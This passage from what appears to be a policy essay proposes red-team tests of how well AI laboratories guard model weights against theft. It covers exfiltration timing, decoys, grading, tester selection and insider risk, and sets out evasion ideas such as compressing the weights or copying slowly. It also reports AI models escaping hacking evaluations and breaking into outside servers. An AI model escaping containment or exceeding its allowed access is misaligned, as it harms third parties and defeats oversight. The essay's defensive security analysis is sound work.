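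With a link ten times as fast, the whole copy takes 4.4 hours, and the same staff lose.

| Time since copying began | Share copied at 100 megabits a second | Share copied at 1,000 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours: the alarm goes off | 7% | 68% |
| 17 hours: an analyst reads it | 38% | 100% |
| 20 hours: the staff cut the link | 45% | 100% |

To stop the file from being stolen over the faster link, somebody would have to read the alarm, get permission and cut the connection in under an hour and a half. The laboratory could slow the link, have someone read alarms at night, or let the analyst cut the link without permission. Testers should record when each step happened, because a record only of the theft wouldn't show which of these changes would help.

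The copy might also take less than 44 hours, because a thief could shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. At a quarter of the size, it would take 11 hours, and the staff in the example would be 9 hours too late. If an administrator can lift the cap, a thief who steals that administrator's account can lift it too. A thief could also copy so slowly that the traffic looks normal, which is a reason to limit the total amount of data that may leave as well as its speed. *AI Security Priorities* suggests network equipment with a mathematical proof that no program can send out more than a set amount. If that amount were 100 gigabytes a month, copying the 2 terabytes would take 20 months.

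### Decoys, secrecy and limits

The testers should never take real weights, because the weights could then leak from the testers' own computers. The laboratory can create a decoy, a file of random numbers with the same size and protection as the real weights. The regulator should check the decoy's location and protection before the attack starts, because stealing it from a less protected server would prove nothing about the security of the real weights, and extra alarms would make the test easier for the laboratory to pass.

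A regulator can use a decoy to test a laboratory's live systems. Tampering is harder to test on live systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore use copies of the training systems, though they admit that this makes the tests less realistic.

Only a small group at the laboratory should know about the test, as in the banks' tests. The group should include a contact at the cloud company and someone senior enough to stop the staff from shutting down the whole service. If the test involves breaking into a building, the guards on duty should also know, even if the people watching the network don't, because an armed guard who doesn't know about the test might shoot someone.

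Before the attack, the regulator and the laboratory should agree on when to stop it. The testers should stop if they reach real weights or customers' private data, if they find signs of a real intruder, or if the defenders are about to cause serious damage. They should also stop if they leave the systems that the owners agreed to include.

In July 2026, poorly contained tests of AI models harmed outsiders. OpenAI models escaped from an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its own models had reached outside systems during evaluations, and two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed, according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026).

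Written instructions are therefore not enough to keep testers within bounds. The regulator should block their tools from connecting to anything outside the agreed systems and have someone on duty who can disconnect them. These precautions matter more if the testers use AI agents, which can do a lot of damage before a supervisor notices.

### Grades, repairs and publication

A regulator of AI laboratories could grade the results by how far the file got and whether anyone noticed, whereas the NRC's January 2026 rules gave every defeat the same grade.

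| Result of the test | Grade | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| The staff stop the testers before they can read the decoy | Held | Repair any weaknesses the testers found |
| Copying begins, but the staff stop it below the threshold | Held late | Repair the weaknesses and show that it can respond faster |
| The testers copy enough to count as a theft, and the staff notice | Lost | Protect the real weights at once, repair the weaknesses and face a retest |
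| The testers copy enough to count as a theft, and nobody notices | Lost unnoticed | Do the same, and search old records for real thefts |
| A mistake in running the test decides the result | No result | Repeat the test |

A test in which the laboratory fails to notice the theft deserves its own grade, because a real thief could already have used the same route. The laboratory should look for evidence of a real theft before old records are deleted.

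A laboratory could protect the weights temporarily by moving them off the exposed server or slowing the network link. For permanent repairs, *AI Security Priorities* gives example deadlines of two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for other serious ones. It also recommends a retest to confirm that the repairs work, and rules for deciding when a laboratory needs to redesign a system instead of patching it. If penalties depend on missing these deadlines rather than on failing the test, the laboratory has less reason to push for an easy test.

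Banerjee and Aarne would keep the results classified and share anonymized lessons among the companies. Outsiders can't tell whether the NRC's tests have become easier. To avoid this problem, the regulator could publish the class of attacker, the help the testers received, the number of results in each grade and the typical time to detection. Because there are only a handful of companies, readers might guess which one failed, so the regulator should wait to publish until that company has passed a retest.

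### Who would play the thieves?

The NRC considered five sources of mock attackers in 2003, and each has an equivalent for testing the protection of model weights. The ratings in the table are inferences, based mostly on who would employ the testers and what the testers would learn.

| Source of testers | Skill | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | Knows the systems well but may share the defenders' blind spots | Very low | No outsider learns anything |
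| A firm that the laboratory hires | Good against criminals, weaker at imitating top states | Low, because the laboratory is a customer | The firm learns the weaknesses of several laboratories |
| A pool of staff from several laboratories | Strong on AI systems | Mixed, because rivals may attack too hard or agree to go easy on each other | Competitors see each other's systems |
| A government team | Depends on whether it can pay enough | High | The regulator learns the secrets |
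| Intelligence or military staff | Probably the highest | High towards the laboratory, but the agency has its own interests | The agency learns a way in and may not reveal its methods |

Drawing testers from the industry, as the NRC chose to do, is probably the worst option for AI. It is useful for guards to take lessons back to their own plants, but a tester from one AI company could take a competitor's secrets back to their employer.

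Intelligence agencies have skills that commercial firms lack, but they may want to keep an unreported software flaw secret for their own operations, which would leave the laboratory unable to repair it. The agencies may also become customers of the companies they test. The NSA has been talking to leading AI companies as it seeks access to their models, according to Defense One (2026), which notes that "access" could mean anything from using a company's service to security testing of classified networks. Foreign customers might also object if an American spy agency had permission to break into the systems that handle their data.

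*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a review which found that attacking networks and attacking AI models are mostly separate fields, each with its own researchers and conferences. Stealing model weights means copying a file, which is mainly a network problem, so network specialists should lead the test, with help from people who know how a laboratory stores and runs its models.

The most workable choice for carrying out the test attacks is probably a commercial firm. The regulator would select and pay the firm, replace it regularly, and recover the cost from the laboratories. This would remove the firm's main reason to please the laboratory it attacks. A few government specialists could join tests that simulate state-level attackers, provided they explain every weakness they use.

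### Where the comparison with nuclear plants is weakest

Inspectors can check a nuclear plant's fence for gaps, but nobody can list all the undiscovered flaws in a laboratory's software, and a team that finds none may have been unlucky. Nevo proposes that the agencies use real unreported flaws, but each use risks revealing the flaw to others. *AI Security Priorities* describes a method that avoids this risk by giving testers the access that such a flaw would have given them. The test then shows whether the remaining defences hold, although somebody must still choose where the imaginary flaw is. The regulator should vary its location, or laboratories will strengthen only the part of the network being tested.

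Such flaws may also become easier to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, says that AI agents can now identify new vulnerabilities on their own. A regulator that lets only its simulated state-level attackers use unknown flaws may soon have to let its simulated criminals use them too.

A spy can stay hidden in a network for a year before copying anything, whereas the attack phase of a bank's security test may last only 12 weeks. A test of an AI laboratory could run for longer with little extra work, because the testers would spend most of the added time waiting. They could place a harmless program on the network in January, leave it alone and return in September. If the staff found it in the meantime, the laboratory would have passed a part of the test that a short attack would miss.

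A regulator may not blackmail an engineer to see whether she gives in, but it can find out what a bribed or threatened engineer could steal by giving testers her access, with her employer's permission. If one person's access is enough to take the weights, the laboratory depends on the honesty of everyone with that access.

Suppose 200 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a given year. The chance that at least one of them is corrupt is:

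1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

If the theft needs two corrupt people, the chance falls to just under 2 per cent. That assumes one person's corruption is independent of the other's, but a foreign agency that has recruited one engineer may well try to recruit a second. The test can confirm that one person can't steal the weights alone, but it can't estimate how many people would accept a bribe. For that risk, *AI Security Priorities* recommends background checks closer to those for government security clearances. It cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

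A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so a laboratory may not notice the theft. This weakens the comparison with nuclear plants, but it is also one of the best reasons for a test, because testers, unlike a real thief, can tell the regulator exactly what they took and when. Before revealing the attack, the regulator could ask the security staff whether any large file had left in the past three months. It should ask the same question at laboratories where no test has taken place, because staff who always suspect a theft would otherwise appear to have detected one.

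A test result may soon be out of date, because an AI laboratory may add servers, suppliers and software within days of the test, whereas a nuclear plant's concrete walls usually stay the same between inspections. Nevo's quarterly schedule would help, but four 12-week attacks would take up 48 weeks a year, so most would have to be shorter.

Combining a long test attack every year or two with small, frequent checks may work better. *AI Security Priorities* suggests continuous assessment and gives the NRC's resident inspectors as a model. At least two work full-time at each reactor site, separately from the teams that visit for particular inspections. At an AI laboratory, resident inspectors could review changes that create a new copy of the weights or a new way for them to leave the laboratory, and call the testers back when a change looks dangerous.

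If five laboratories were each tested once a year, the regulator would have only five results a year, too few to tell whether a bad year reflected weaker security or chance. It could still learn from the times that the testers recorded. It could also test each laboratory thoroughly, because it wouldn't have to divide its staff among more than 50 sites, as the NRC does.

The NRC licenses nuclear plants and can order an unsafe one to shut down. AI laboratories have no comparable licence, but the US government already has some power over them. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a security training course, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching them off for all customers. The order relied on export controls, and it isn't clear that the department could use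 those to punish weak security.

Congress could require companies to get government approval before they train a leading model, which *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends partly to protect the model from theft. The regulator could refuse approval until a laboratory had fixed its weaknesses and passed a retest. This would protect the weights better than suspending an existing model, because a thief could still copy the weights from the laboratory's servers after the service was switched off.
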